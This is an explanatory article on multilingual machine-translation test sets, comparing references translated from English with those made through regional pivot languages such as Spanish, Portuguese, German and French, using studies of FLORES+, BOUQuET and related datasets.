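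The counts behind these percentages are probably small. The rise from 17.6% to 23.5% for Russian paragraphs would fit an increase from 3 to 4 sentences out of 17. The researchers call the study qualitative, and it covers only three languages, none of them low-resource.

The finding also doesn't extend to the hotel clerk's question. A translator can work out from the story that the car is new, but nothing in *Are you sure you want to go back to the village alone?* shows that the guest is a woman. The ten features included neither gender nor polite forms of "you". The translators also had whole paragraphs and notes, so the rates may be higher than for isolated sentences like those in FLORES.

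### Other pivots have gaps too

Replacing English with another pivot exchanges one set of gaps for another.

| Does the grammar show... | English | Spanish | Written Mandarin | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one "you" or several? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a familiar or a polite "you"? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the speaker's gender in "I am tired"? | No | Yes | No | No |
| "he" or "she"? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
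| whether "we" includes the listener? | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| past or present on the verb? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

English and Hausa have different words for "he" and "she", but Indonesian uses one word for both, so someone translating from Indonesian into Hausa may have to guess a person's gender where someone translating from English would not. Mandarin and Indonesian can express time with words like "yesterday" or "already", but when a sentence has no such word, the translator may have to guess the tense. These gaps matter only if the target language marks the distinction. For example, a pivot language without gender causes no problem in a translation into Hungarian, which has no gender either.

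An experiment with translation systems supports choosing a pivot language that marks the distinctions the target language needs. In *Gender Lost In Translation*, Cabrera and Niehues (2023) tested translation between Italian and French, a pair absent from their models' training data, on 278 sentences from TED talks available in both languages. In 120 sentences, the gendered word describes the speaker, as in "I felt alienated". Italian and French both mark this gender, but English doesn't. For these sentences, translating through an intermediate language with more gender marking preserved feminine and masculine forms more evenly than translating directly. Human translators working from English without notes also lack the speaker's gender, though they can sometimes infer it from the surrounding text.

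Most of the distinctions that Spanish marks and English doesn't would go unused in translation into Guaraní, which has no grammatical gender and no separate polite pronoun for "you". Like Spanish, Guaraní does distinguish "you" for one person (*nde*) from "you" for several (*peẽ*). It also distinguishes *ñande*, "we" including the listener, from *ore*, "we" without the listener, which neither English nor Spanish does. Indonesian makes this distinction, but hardly anyone speaks both Indonesian and Guaraní. A short note in the Spanish version, like those MeDLEy's translators wrote, would give a Guaraní translator the same information.

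## The language in which test sentences are first written

A pivot such as Spanish can supply details that English leaves out, but it doesn't change what a sentence is about. About 9 million people speak Emakhuwa in Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese. Ali, Lopes Cardoso and Sousa-Silva (2024), in *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings*, translated FLORES+ into Emakhuwa from Portuguese because their translators were proficient only in those two languages. The translators still had to write about the thickness of the Moon's crust and the religion of Vatican City's citizens, because English-language Wikimedia sites had articles on both. Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026), in *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, later added three more Mozambican varieties in the same way. They note that the Portuguese text is itself a translation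 of the English sentences from which every other version derives.

The pivot did make some subjects easier to write about. The Emakhuwa team gave its translators a glossary made from Portuguese–Emakhuwa dictionaries and Radio Mozambique's list of political, sports and social terms. The translators said it kept them from borrowing Portuguese words where Emakhuwa already had its own. The glossary could not help where no Emakhuwa term existed.

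Complaints about FLORES+ often mix problems that a different pivot could solve with problems that only different text could solve.

### Fifty sentences in four languages

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker per language to re-check FLORES+ in Asante Twi (Ghana), Japanese, Jinghpaw (mainly northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani (mainly Iran). All four annotators were fluent in English and had a university affiliation and some translation experience. They compared each translation with the English, labelled errors using the categories from Goyal and colleagues, and rated each error as minor, major or critical. The work went slowly because the sentences were so technical, so the researchers limited it to the first 50 in each language.

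| | Judged correct, of 50 | Critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

FLORES-101 required a score of at least 90, but Goyal and colleagues didn't publish the formula, so Taguchi and colleagues devised two of their own. The score by sentence gives three points for a correct sentence, two for one with a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical error, then divides the total by the maximum, so a set with one minor error in every sentence would score 67. The score by word deducts one point for a minor error, five for a major one and ten for a critical one, relative to the total number of words. Asante Twi passes on one formula but falls well short of 90 on the other. Jinghpaw fails on both, and its annotator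 made about 76 edits for every 100 words.

With one annotator per language, nobody can tell whether a second speaker would have agreed. FLORES also averages between three and four sentences per article, so if the set follows article order, the 50 sentences come from only about fourteen articles. A couple of reports on motor racing would then strongly affect the annotators' impressions. Still, neither problem is likely to explain a result as poor as one correct sentence out of 50.

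### What another pivot could have prevented

In one of the English sentences, police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because they had to balance the right to protest against the traffic building up. In the annotator's back-translation of the Jinghpaw version, people are told to move sideways and organise the houses blocking the way. Understanding the English sentence takes no knowledge of English-speaking countries, so the most likely explanation is that the translator misread it or worked carelessly. A translator who read another language better than English might have got it right working from that language.

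Other complaints concern the subject matter. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no widely accepted terms for a "net point" in tennis, a "goal" in soccer or a "pit stop" in motor racing. Jinghpaw also has no native word for "spring", because Kachin State, where it is spoken, doesn't have four seasons. Neither the Jinghpaw nor the Asante Twi annotator knew how to translate a sporting "season". The Japanese annotator had never come across the term "co-driver", which suggests that unfamiliar subjects cause trouble even in a language with plenty of dictionaries.

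The table sorts some of the complaints by what could plausibly have prevented them.

| Complaint | A different pivot? | Different text? |
|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw: protesters told to organise houses | Yes, if the translator knew it better than English | Perhaps, if the sentences were simpler |
| Jinghpaw: no accepted term for "pit stop" | Only if speakers borrow the pivot's term | Yes |
| Jinghpaw: no word for "spring" | No | Yes |
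| Japanese: the London place name "Aldwych" spelled as if it ended in *-wick* | Probably not | Yes |
| Japanese: news reports in the polite style used for speech | No | No, but clearer instructions would help |
| South Azerbaijani: wrong or missing breaks between letters | No | No |

The last row accounts for much of South Azerbaijani's poor result. The annotator marked spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences and reported that the translators consistently mishandled an invisible character that keeps certain letters apart. Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that modern spelling varies on this point.

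English wording can also cause errors when the subject has nothing to do with English-speaking countries. In one English sentence, the Taiwanese politician Hsieh Chang-ting argues that the photogenic Ma Ying-jeou was "more style than substance". In the Japanese version, he argues that Ma looks better in photographs than in person. Readers in Japan probably know more about Taiwanese politics than most readers in Britain do, but the English phrase caused an error that a Japanese reporter writing from scratch would have avoided.

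Taguchi and colleagues did not test whether Burmese, the official language of Myanmar, would have been a better pivot for Jinghpaw. It is reasonable to guess that it would, since Jinghpaw speakers who went to school there have usually studied in Burmese. But *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), a paper on a Burmese test for language models, reports mistranslations and word-for-word renderings in the Burmese versions of FLORES+ and of Belebele, a reading test built on FLORES passages. Someone would have to correct the Burmese sentences first, and a Jinghpaw translator would still have to find a word for "pit stop".

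### Training a model on Jinghpaw stories

Taguchi and colleagues also tested whether a higher FLORES+ score means a better Jinghpaw translation system. They further trained two of Meta's NLLB models, which already covered Jinghpaw, on text they considered more natural. Most of it was 38,113 sentences from folktales and accounts of Kachin history and culture, told in Jinghpaw and translated into English. They also used 3,151 example sentences from a dictionary. They tested the models on stories held back from training, on 222 sentences of dialogue from a Jinghpaw reader, and on FLORES+.

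These are the BLEU scores for the larger model before and after training on the stories and the dictionary.

| Test text | Jinghpaw to English, before | After | English to Jinghpaw, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.3 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 12.3 |
| Dialogue | 16.7 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 22.8 |
| FLORES+ | 14.0 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 3.7 |

A developer who chose between these models by their FLORES+ scores would pick the one that is worse at stories and conversation, which is a good reason not to rely on FLORES+ alone for Jinghpaw. This result is much weaker evidence about the effect of writing test sentences in English, because the stories differ from FLORES+ in genre, difficulty and translation quality as well as original language.

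The gain on stories is unsurprising, since the training and test sentences came from the same collection. The dialogue is a better test, but Keita Kurabe, one of the researchers, compiled the reader, the dictionary and the story collection. Training on his dictionary sentences alone raised the larger model's score for translating the dialogue into English from 16.7 to 24.6, while training on the much larger set of stories alone raised it only to 18.1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shared vocabulary or a shared style of translation.

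The drop on FLORES+ also has more than one possible cause. A model trained further on folktales will probably get worse at news, whatever language the news was first written in. Poor Jinghpaw references can't explain the drop in translation into English, where the reference is the original Wikimedia sentence, but there the model has to translate from the faulty Jinghpaw text. News first written in Jinghpaw and carefully translated into English would make a fairer comparison, since it would match FLORES+ in genre but not in original language.

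### How much copying names is worth

News and travel writing contain many names, and a system can often copy a name without understanding the sentence around it. To measure how much this helps, Taguchi and colleagues built fake translations for languages that use the Latin alphabet. They had GPT-4o list the names in each English sentence, then added the word "dummy" 50 times so that BLEU wouldn't penalise the output for being short. The fake translations averaged a BLEU score of 0.29, which the researchers say calls the benchmark's robustness into question.

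BLEU can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and the 0.29 here is out of 100, so copying names alone earns almost nothing. The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies by 100, and the fake translations couldn't have scored 0.29 out of 1, which would put them on a par with a decent translation system. Even a complete, perfect 21-word translation followed by the 50 dummy words would match the reference on only 21 of 71 words, 20 of 70 pairs, 19 of 69 three-word runs and 18 of 68 four-word runs, for a score of 28 out of 100. Copied names alone must score far less. Part of the 0.29 may also come from smoothing, a small credit that the software gives where no runs of a certain length match.

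Names affect the score more when the rest of the translation is good. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced names in FLORES source sentences and scored the output against the original references. About 640 of the 997 sentences they used contained names. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with no reported training on FLORES, lost about 5 BLEU points on average when one name per sentence changed and about 10 when all of them did. A changed name no longer matches the reference, and neither does any longer word sequence that includes it.

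The results of the two experiments are compatible. A system that gets only the names right scores almost nothing, but a good system would lose several points by getting them wrong. Any test set with many names would have this property, even one first written in Jinghpaw, so changing the pivot wouldn't remove it.

### How linguists wrote BOUQuET

The researchers behind BOUQuET replaced the text itself. Andrews and colleagues had linguists write 250 new sentences in each of eight languages: Egyptian Arabic (with Modern Standard Arabic where speakers would switch to it), French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. Every linguist filled in the same template of 58 paragraphs, which covered eight domains:

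- instructions
- conversations
- fiction
- social media posts
- comments on social media
- other web pages
- reflective pieces
- a miscellany that includes speeches and signs

The linguists also had a list of features to include, such as unusual word orders, different tenses and grammatical persons, slang and the occasional emoji.

Text first written in a language isn't always about a local subject. The first Egyptian paragraph is a recipe for a well-known Egyptian dish, but the first Mandarin one explains how to set up a screen lock on a phone. The Indonesian and Egyptian conversations both include someone asking when they are going to meet. Such overlaps were rare, though, with an automatic comparison of the English versions finding only 14 closely similar pairs among the 2,000 sentences.

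Andrews and colleagues analysed collections such as Reddit posts, Project Gutenberg books and CNN articles, which are largely in English, to decide how long and difficult the text in each domain should be. The linguists then wrote in their own languages, but followed a plan based partly on how people write in English.

The eight versions were translated into one another through English. A translator working from the Spanish version into Wayuu, an Indigenous language of Colombia and Venezuela, therefore reads only 250 sentences that were originally written in Spanish. The other 1,750 of the 2,000 were translated from English.

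Andrews and colleagues published 504 sentences for development and 864 for testing, and planned to keep the remaining 632 hidden. (One of their tables gives 628, but only 632 brings the total to 2,000.) They planned a hidden part because developers may train models on published tests, deliberately or not. Tan and colleagues examined Bloomz, a language model whose documented training data include FLORES. It scored 40 to 90 BLEU when translating FLORES into languages such as Tamil and Malayalam, but close to zero on two other test sets of translation from English into the same languages. Newly written text in any language avoids this problem at first, but only the hidden part stays protected after publication.

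### Fourteen systems on three test sets

Andrews and colleagues tested 14 translation systems on BOUQuET, FLORES+ and NTREX-128, translating between BOUQuET's eight original languages and English. All the systems had downloadable weights, and most had around 10 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers ranked them by CometKiwi, a quality-estimation metric that runs from 0 to 1. They counted how many systems changed rank between test sets and calculated the correlation between the scores.

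| Test sets | Unit | Systems in a different position, of 14 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ and NTREX-128 | Sentence | 4 | 0.99 |
| BOUQuET and FLORES+ | Sentence | 3 | 0.95 |
| BOUQuET and NTREX-128 | Sentence | 7 | 0.95 |
| BOUQuET and NTREX-128 | Paragraph | 11 | 0.92 |

Andrews and colleagues take the changes in ranking as a hint that the test sets pose different challenges, and say they still need to investigate which linguistic challenges BOUQuET adds. Attributing the changes to the language of the original text would be a mistake, because FLORES+ and NTREX-128 were both first written in English, yet four systems changed position between them, compared with three between BOUQuET and FLORES+. Many of the systems were also almost tied. On BOUQuET sentences, six of the 14 scored between 0.66 and 0.68, so a tiny difference could reorder them.

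The test sets also differ in several other ways. Andrews and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate the difficulty of the English sentences on the CEFR scale, from A1 (scored as 1) to C2 (scored as 6).

| | BOUQuET | FLORES+ | NTREX-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written in | Eight languages other than English | English | English |
| Kind of text | Eight domains, including chat and fiction | News, travel guides, children's non-fiction | News |
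| Average words per English sentence, by domain | 14 to 19 | 23 to 24 | 24 |
| Average difficulty, by domain | 1.9 to 3.4 | 3.4 to 3.7 | 3.6 |

BOUQuET's hardest domain is about as difficult as the easiest part of FLORES+, and average scores were higher on BOUQuET. Andrews and colleagues wanted easy sentences so that volunteers could translate them. But a system that is good at chat and poor at news could move up the ranking on BOUQuET for that reason alone.

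The largest change, at paragraph level, could also be explained by text length. BOUQuET paragraphs average 55 words, while the units taken from NTREX-128 average 389. A system trained on single sentences, as NLLB was, will struggle with the longer text in any language. The reported correlation of 0.92 is also doubtful, because the paragraph scores printed in the paper give about 0.06. Most of the discrepancy comes from two systems, MADLAD-3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which score much higher than the rest on NTREX-128 paragraphs. Without them the correlation is about 0.89, so the printed scores may contain an error.

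All nine languages in the comparison are widely used, so it provides no evidence about Guaraní or Jinghpaw. The ranking also can't show whether BOUQuET's references are better than those in FLORES+, because CometKiwi doesn't use reference translations.

Alastruey and colleagues later published scores for many more languages, using chrF++, which does compare output with references. Fourteen systems, mostly different from the earlier ones, appear in both their BOUQuET and FLORES+ results. When these systems are ranked by overall average, only 4 of the 91 pairs change order between the two benchmarks. The rankings largely agree even though the texts differ and the averages cover different sets of languages, with 275 language versions in BOUQuET and 213 in FLORES+. The original language of the test sentences could still matter for individual languages, since averages over hundreds of languages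 can hide large changes in a few.

### Changing only the local content

A cleaner test would change one thing and keep everything else the same. *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this by adapting FLORES sentences to other places. The researchers chose 200 sentences with at least two names each and had GPT-5.5 replace the names of people, organisations and places with local equivalents while keeping the sentence structure. An annotator who knew both languages and had lived in the place then checked each sentence. The resulting dataset covers 27 combinations of language and place, and the researchers used it to test 32 models on translation into English.

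The models ranked almost the same on the original and the localised sentences, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 for every combination. A developer choosing among the 32 models would usually have made the same decision with either version.

The scores themselves changed a little more, and for two languages Chen and colleagues moved the same sentences to several countries.

| Source language | Sentences moved to | Average change in BLEU |
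|---|---|---|
| Chinese | United States | +0.9 |
| Chinese | United Kingdom | −1.0 |
| Chinese | China | −1.5 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.3 |
| Hindi | United States | +1.4 |
| Hindi | India | +1.0 |
| Hindi | Germany | −0.3 |

American content was the easiest in both languages, which Chen and colleagues attribute to training data that favours the United States. British content was harder, so the advantage doesn't extend to English-speaking countries in general. The changes in BLEU are only a rough guide, because each version has its own English references, and a single annotator edited each one. But a Chinese speaker who counted errors across ten models also found the fewest on the American sentences, with 199, compared with 279 on the British ones and 277 on the Chinese ones. Of the errors on the Chinese sentences, 54 were misspellings of Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, a problem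 that the other two versions didn't have.

Score changes were generally small, but Aya Expanse 8B lost 8.9 BLEU points on average when the content changed, and Seed-X 7B lost 9.7. Chen and colleagues suspect that these two models are overfitted to FLORES, although they found no sign that either repeats FLORES sentences word for word. If they are right, the original FLORES scores exaggerate how well both models translate.

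*Cultivar* isolates local content better than the comparison between BOUQuET and FLORES+ does, but it doesn't isolate the original language. A sentence whose setting is changed from London to Shanghai keeps the structure an English-speaking writer gave it, and it is still something an English news site or travel guide would publish. To measure the effect of the original language, researchers would need sentences on the same subjects, at the same level of difficulty, written independently by Chinese and English authors, which neither BOUQuET nor *Cultivar* provides.

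## Translating through a regional language instead of English

A team that translated FLORES into Guaraní from its Spanish version could hire translators who understood every sentence. But the Spanish version is itself a translation, so its mistakes would carry over into the Guaraní. Whether the result would be more accurate than a translation from English depends on how often translators make mistakes at each step.

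### One step or two

Suppose that a translated sentence is either right or wrong, and define three error rates:

- *a* is the share of sentences that go wrong between English and the pivot, here Spanish
- *b* is the share that go wrong between the pivot and the target language, here Guaraní
- *c* is the share that go wrong when translators work directly from English into the target language

A sentence survives the route through Spanish only if both translators get it right. If mistakes in one step have nothing to do with mistakes in the other, (1 − a)(1 − b) of the sentences survive, against 1 − c on the direct route. The regional pivot gives better references when

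$$(1-a)(1-b) > 1-c$$

In an illustrative case, the error rates are 3% for English to Spanish, 8% for Spanish to Guaraní and 20% for English to Guaraní. Of 1,000 English sentences, 970 reach Spanish correctly, and about 892 of those reach Guaraní correctly. The route through Spanish therefore gets about 10.8% of sentences wrong, compared with 20% on the direct route.

The break-even point is b = 1 − (1 − c)/(1 − a), which is 17.5% with these numbers, so the Spanish–Guaraní translators could make twice as many mistakes as assumed and the route through Spanish would still be better. The table gives the break-even point for other rates.

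| Errors in the pivot version (a) | c = 10% | c = 20% | c = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.2% | 17.5% | 38.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 20% | Pivot always loses | 0% | 25% |

The condition is equivalent to c − b > a(1 − b), so translators working from the regional language have to outperform those working from English by roughly the error rate of the pivot version.

A rate of 3% for the pivot version may be too low. In a small re-check of FLORES+, Taguchi and colleagues found critical errors in 8% of the Japanese sentences and 26% of the Jinghpaw ones. If the Burmese version were as good as the Japanese, a Jinghpaw translator working from Burmese could make critical errors in nearly a fifth of sentences and still match the error rate of the existing Jinghpaw version.

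### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that mistakes in the two steps are unrelated, but difficult sentences probably cause trouble in both. The total would be 8% if every sentence that went wrong in the 3% step also went wrong in the 8% step, and 11% if the mistakes never overlapped, so the assumption matters little when error rates are low. Having a reviewer check the Spanish against the English has a similarly small effect, since catching half the mistakes in the Spanish would cut the total from 10.8% to 9.4%.

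The rule also gives every mistake the same weight. A translator who struggles with English may produce nonsense, like the Jinghpaw sentence about organising houses, while a competent relay through a regional language more often loses some nuance. Counting wrong sentences may therefore understate the advantage of the regional pivot.

A more serious problem is that weak English causes only some of the mistakes on the direct route. Dale and colleagues describe a revision of the Norwegian Bokmål version of FLORES+ that changed two thirds of the sentences. Norwegians are among the best non-native readers of English, yet the text contained anglicisms, word-for-word renderings and agreement errors. Some of the changes may have been matters of taste. But where careless writing or unsettled spelling causes most of the errors, b will be close to c, and an extra step can only add mistakes.

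Finally, the rule uses the English sentence as the standard. This suits an English-to-Guaraní test, where the English is the system's input. In a Spanish-to-Guaraní test, a reference made from the Spanish matches the system's input even where the Spanish differs from the English. The table gives the number of translation steps between the system's input and the Guaraní reference for FLORES sentences.

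| Direction tested | Guaraní made from English | Guaraní made from Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English to Guaraní | 1 | 2 |
| Spanish to Guaraní | 2 | 1 |
| French to Guaraní | 2 | 3 |

For Spanish to Guaraní, probably the direction that matters most in Paraguay, the condition becomes 1 − b > (1 − a)(1 − c). If a is 3% and c is 20%, the Spanish-based reference is better as long as b is below 22.4%, so its translators could be slightly worse than those working from English. For French to Guaraní, both routes include the step from English to French, so the original condition applies.

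### Counting steps in BOUQuET

BOUQuET has eight original languages, and Andrews and colleagues translated between them through English. They therefore needed translators for only 16 directions, eight into English and eight out of it. Translating every language directly into every other would have taken 64.

| Sentences first written in | Guaraní made from English | Guaraní made from Spanish |
|---|---|---|
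| Spanish (250) | Spanish → English → Guaraní: 2 steps | Spanish → Guaraní: 1 step |
| The other seven languages (1,750), for example Hindi | Hindi → English → Guaraní: 2 steps | Hindi → English → Spanish → Guaraní: 3 steps |
| Average | 2 | 2.75 |

A contributor who translates from Spanish to avoid depending on English therefore gets a longer chain of translations for seven sentences in eight, and each of those chains still passes through English. None of the 2,000 original sentences was written in Swahili, so a translator working from a Swahili version made from English would be three steps away from all of them.

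The average number of steps is a poor guide to quality, however, because some steps are harder than others. The linguists translated their own sentences into English, so they knew exactly what they had meant. The second step of the longer chain is from English to Spanish, and a very large number of professionals translate between those languages. The risky step is the one into Guaraní, which every route includes.

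Suppose translators make mistakes in 3% of sentences at each step between major languages, and the error rates into Guaraní are still 8% from Spanish and 20% from English. The route through Spanish, which averages 2.75 steps, would then leave 12.8% of the Guaraní sentences wrong, and the two-step route through English would leave 22.4% wrong. The break-even point for b, the error rate from Spanish into Guaraní, is 18.2%. This is slightly higher than the 17.5% for FLORES because the sentences first written in Spanish skip English.

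The notes that BOUQuET's linguists attached to their sentences should also reduce losses along the chain, but they help on both routes.

### Portuguese in Mozambique

Several teams have already extended test sets by translating from a language other than English. These projects differ mainly in whether anyone compared the translations with the English version.

| Language | Text the translators worked from | Use of the English |
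|---|---|---|
| Emakhuwa | Portuguese | None |
| Xichangana, Mozambican Nyanja, Sena | Portuguese | None |
| Romansh, in six varieties | German | Optional, where the German was ambiguous |
| Ladin, in two varieties | German, Italian, Friulian and English | One of four texts |
| Aragonese | Machine draft from Spanish | Final reviewer only |

Ali and colleagues assigned the Emakhuwa development sentences to one translator and the test sentences to another, and each then edited the other's work. Three other professionals rated every translation from 0 to 100, and any sentence that averaged below 70 went back to the translator. The raters agreed moderately well on accuracy, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on whether a sentence followed standard spelling, with correlations of 0.35 for the development sentences and 0.27 for the test sentences.

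To check whether the raters were paying attention, the team included bad machine translations that should have scored below 35. Two raters' median scores for these were below 35 and the third's was above it, so some of the average scores used to accept translations were probably too high.

The ratings measure only the step from Portuguese to Emakhuwa, not the earlier step from English to Portuguese, so a translation that faithfully repeats a mistake in the Portuguese deserves full marks. In the sentence about the Moon's crust, the meaning shifts slightly because the crust is thicker "under the highlands" in English but under the *montanhas*, or mountains, in Portuguese. The Portuguese translator also replaced "it" with *a camada*, "the layer", which would help an Emakhuwa translator who saw the sentence on its own.

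In the 2026 project on Xichangana, Mozambican Nyanja and Sena, Ali and colleagues chose Portuguese because all their translators knew it well, but not all knew English well. Portuguese is also the language of school and administration in Mozambique. The researchers say they consider a translator's proficiency more important to the quality of a reference than starting from the original text. In terms of the rule, they expect c − b to be larger than a.

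The researchers hired two trained linguists per language, all native speakers living where the language is spoken. Software highlighted glossary terms and flagged translations with missing numbers or suspicious lengths, and a second person had to approve each sentence. The researchers report no error rate, but they found 40 Xichangana sentences with fewer than half as many words as their counterparts in Tsonga, a close relative spoken in South Africa. Some may be missing content, though Xichangana writers also appear to join words that Tsonga writers separate.

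Two of the printed examples show how the Portuguese influenced later translations. In a sentence about photons being smaller than "the stuff that makes up atoms", the Portuguese translator rendered "stuff" as *partículas*, "particles". The Xichangana and Mozambican Nyanja translators then used words for "parts", while the Tsonga and Chichewa translators, who worked from English, used words for "things". In another sentence, an "intriguing village" became an *intrigante vila* in Portuguese. A *vila* in Mozambique is a small town, and the Nyanja translator borrowed the word unchanged. A Chichewa translator in Malawi had used *mudzi*, the ordinary word for a village.

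Neither change is a serious mistake, and "particles" is arguably clearer than "stuff". But a system that translates the English "stuff" as "things" would not match the Mozambican references on that word.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the translations may have picked up phrasing and errors from the Portuguese, and leave a control set translated from English for later work. If the true error rates were 10.8% and 20%, about 240 sentences translated by each route would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Finding judges who read English, Portuguese and Sena would be harder.

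### Translators with more than one text

Romansh has between 40,000 and 60,000 speakers, and even in Graubünden, the Swiss canton it comes from, only about 15% of people speak it as their main language. Its regional varieties differ so much in writing that Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues produced six sets of references for *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (2025), covering five regional varieties and the standard used in official documents. They hired professionals who were native speakers of both German and the relevant variety. The German text was authoritative, but the spreadsheet also showed the English beside it.

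According to the instructions to translators, much of the slang in the social media posts has probably become less cryptic when translated from English into German. The clearer German text makes the Romansh translator's job easier, but it also makes the resulting test less like social media.

Two linguists from Lia Rumantscha, the main Romansh language organisation, reviewed a sample covering some of the varieties, and every translator received their comments. Vamvas and colleagues also ran a program trained to tell the varieties apart, which assigned 81% of the translations to the right one. Its accuracy was lowest for Puter, at 68%, and it labelled most of the Puter translations it got wrong as the neighbouring variety, Vallader. The results confirm that translators mostly kept to their own variety, but the program doesn't check whether the translations are accurate, and the researchers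 publish no count of errors in meaning.

Dale and colleagues report that a team translated FLORES+ into the Val Badia variety of Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, with German, Italian, Friulian and English versions to consult. The team then translated it into the Gherdëina variety, with the Val Badia text as an additional reference. The German and Italian texts could help because most Ladin speakers know both languages, and the Friulian text could help because Friulian is closely related to Ladin. Dale and colleagues mention no quality scores for either version.

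Translators who work from several texts can often catch a mistake in the Italian version by comparing it with the German or English. This method requires translators who read several languages well, and they are easier to find in the Alps than in Sena-speaking villages.

The clearest sign of what relay translation loses comes from Aragonese, which about 25,000 people in north-eastern Spain know to some degree. In *Expanding the FLORES+ Multilingual Benchmark*, Pérez-Ortiz, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2024) translated the Spanish version of FLORES+ with a rule-based program and had specialists correct the output. They chose this method because qualified Aragonese translators were scarce, time was short and rule-based programs work well between closely related languages. A member of the Aragonese language academy then checked the text against the English and changed "an important number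 of translations" to match it better.

The final review changed about 27% of the words in the test sentences. It is unknown how many of those changes corrected meaning lost in the Spanish, because the reviewer was also bringing the text into line with the academy's standards.

The same project drafted Aranese, a variety of Occitan, from Catalan. The first reviewer changed about 0.1% of the words in the test sentences, and native speakers at the Aranese language institute then changed about 70%. The first reviewer was either following different norms or accepting whatever the machine produced. When a regional pivot makes fluent machine drafts possible, it also makes it easier for reviewers to accept them without careful thought.

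### A French version for Occitan and Picard

*A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) presents a French translation of the roughly 6,000 sentences in Meta's training set NLLB-Seed, now called OLDI-Seed. The French text is meant as a pivot from which others can later translate into regional languages of France, such as Occitan, Picard and Francoprovençal. *No Language Left Behind* reports that Meta's translators worked directly from English for 39 languages.

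Marmonier and colleagues argue that translators into languages such as Occitan and Picard are far more likely to be native speakers of French than of English. They add that speakers of these languages generally turn to French for technical subjects, so a translator can adapt the French term for "nanoimprint lithography" more naturally than the English one. This saves work only if the French term is correct, and the team spent much of its effort verifying terms.

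The researchers estimated that a professional translation of the 136,656 words would cost around €50,000, or 37 cents a word, and preferred to keep the money for the regional languages. Instead, two native French speakers with C2 English chose among nine machine drafts of each sentence and corrected the best one. In 49% of cases, at least one draft needed no correction. On MetricX-24, which runs from 0 (best) to 25, the corrected text averaged 2.08 and the best machine system 2.22, a small difference given how much research went into terminology. The researchers noticed during the project that another automatic metric was insensitive to correct terminology, and the same may be true of MetricX-24.

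The English text also caused problems. One sentence had "prospectively" where the writer meant "respectively", and another broke off after "ca." The main verb is unclear in "The first genetically modified ornamentals commercialized altered color". The French team followed the Italian version, in which the plants changed colour, and noted that the Spanish translator had read the sentence differently.

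A team that resolves such a puzzle in the pivot saves every later translator from having to do so. But if it guesses wrong, all of them will repeat the guess without seeing that there was a choice. Someone translating into Occitan from French and someone translating into Asturian from Spanish could now produce sentences with different meanings, even if both translate their source faithfully. Marmonier and colleagues also admit that some of the English text's clumsiness survives in their French, and plan revisions if regional translators run into problems.

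### The case for English

Since FLORES+ and WMT24++ consist of English originals, translating from English sets a to zero. A benchmark team with enough money can also reduce c by hiring better translators, paying for another review or sending bad work back. Reviewers who read only Portuguese and Sena can't reduce a. So a team that can find even a few people with excellent English who know the target language well should usually use them.

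Translating every version directly from English also keeps any two versions within two translation steps of each other. An Emakhuwa text made from Portuguese and a Jinghpaw text made from Burmese would be four steps apart (Emakhuwa to Portuguese to English to Burmese to Jinghpaw). The 10,100 directions of FLORES-101 are useful partly because users know that every version was translated from English. With mixed pivots, a developer who compares scores for English to Sena and English to Chichewa is also comparing a reference made in two steps with one made in a single step.

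If different people translate from English into four languages, they will mostly make different mistakes, and averaging scores over the languages will dilute their effect. But a mistake in a Portuguese pivot can carry over into Emakhuwa, Xichangana, Nyanja and Sena. Low scores on that sentence in all four languages would look like strong evidence that a system can't handle it, even if the mistake caused them.

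Translators can also get more help when they work from English. Anyone maintaining a benchmark is likely to read English, and the articles behind FLORES are in English, so a translator who follows the link for context needs English even when working from Portuguese. Translation programs, quality metrics and human reviewers are easier to find for pairs that include English. Even the French team, which wanted to spare others from having to work from English, relied on nine English-to-French machine drafts and a British colleague who could explain the odd sentences.

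This last advantage partly favours regional pivots, too. Reviewers and tools for English–Portuguese are plentiful, so the Portuguese version is the easiest part of the chain to improve. Correcting 100 mistakes in the Portuguese FLORES+ before translation began would prevent up to 400 mistakes in the four Mozambican sets, more than a reviewer of the Sena version alone could prevent. The other arguments for English still hold, but they all depend on having a translator who understands the English sentence, and the team had none for Emakhuwa.

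### What contributors have to document

The Open Language Data Initiative's rule follows from this balance. It encourages translation from English but allows another pivot if contributors document it. Keeping English as the default leaves most versions one step from the original. The exception makes room for languages whose qualified translators don't read English, and Dale and colleagues call English-centric datasets a barrier for those communities. The rule doesn't require contributors to prove that the pivot gave better translations, which almost none of them could do.

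Documentation lets users distinguish references translated from English from those translated from a regional language. For example, the Open Language Data Initiative's dataset card for Emakhuwa records that two bilingual translators worked from Portuguese. A developer who finds a surprisingly low English-to-Emakhuwa score can then check whether the system translated poorly or the Portuguese differs in meaning from the English.

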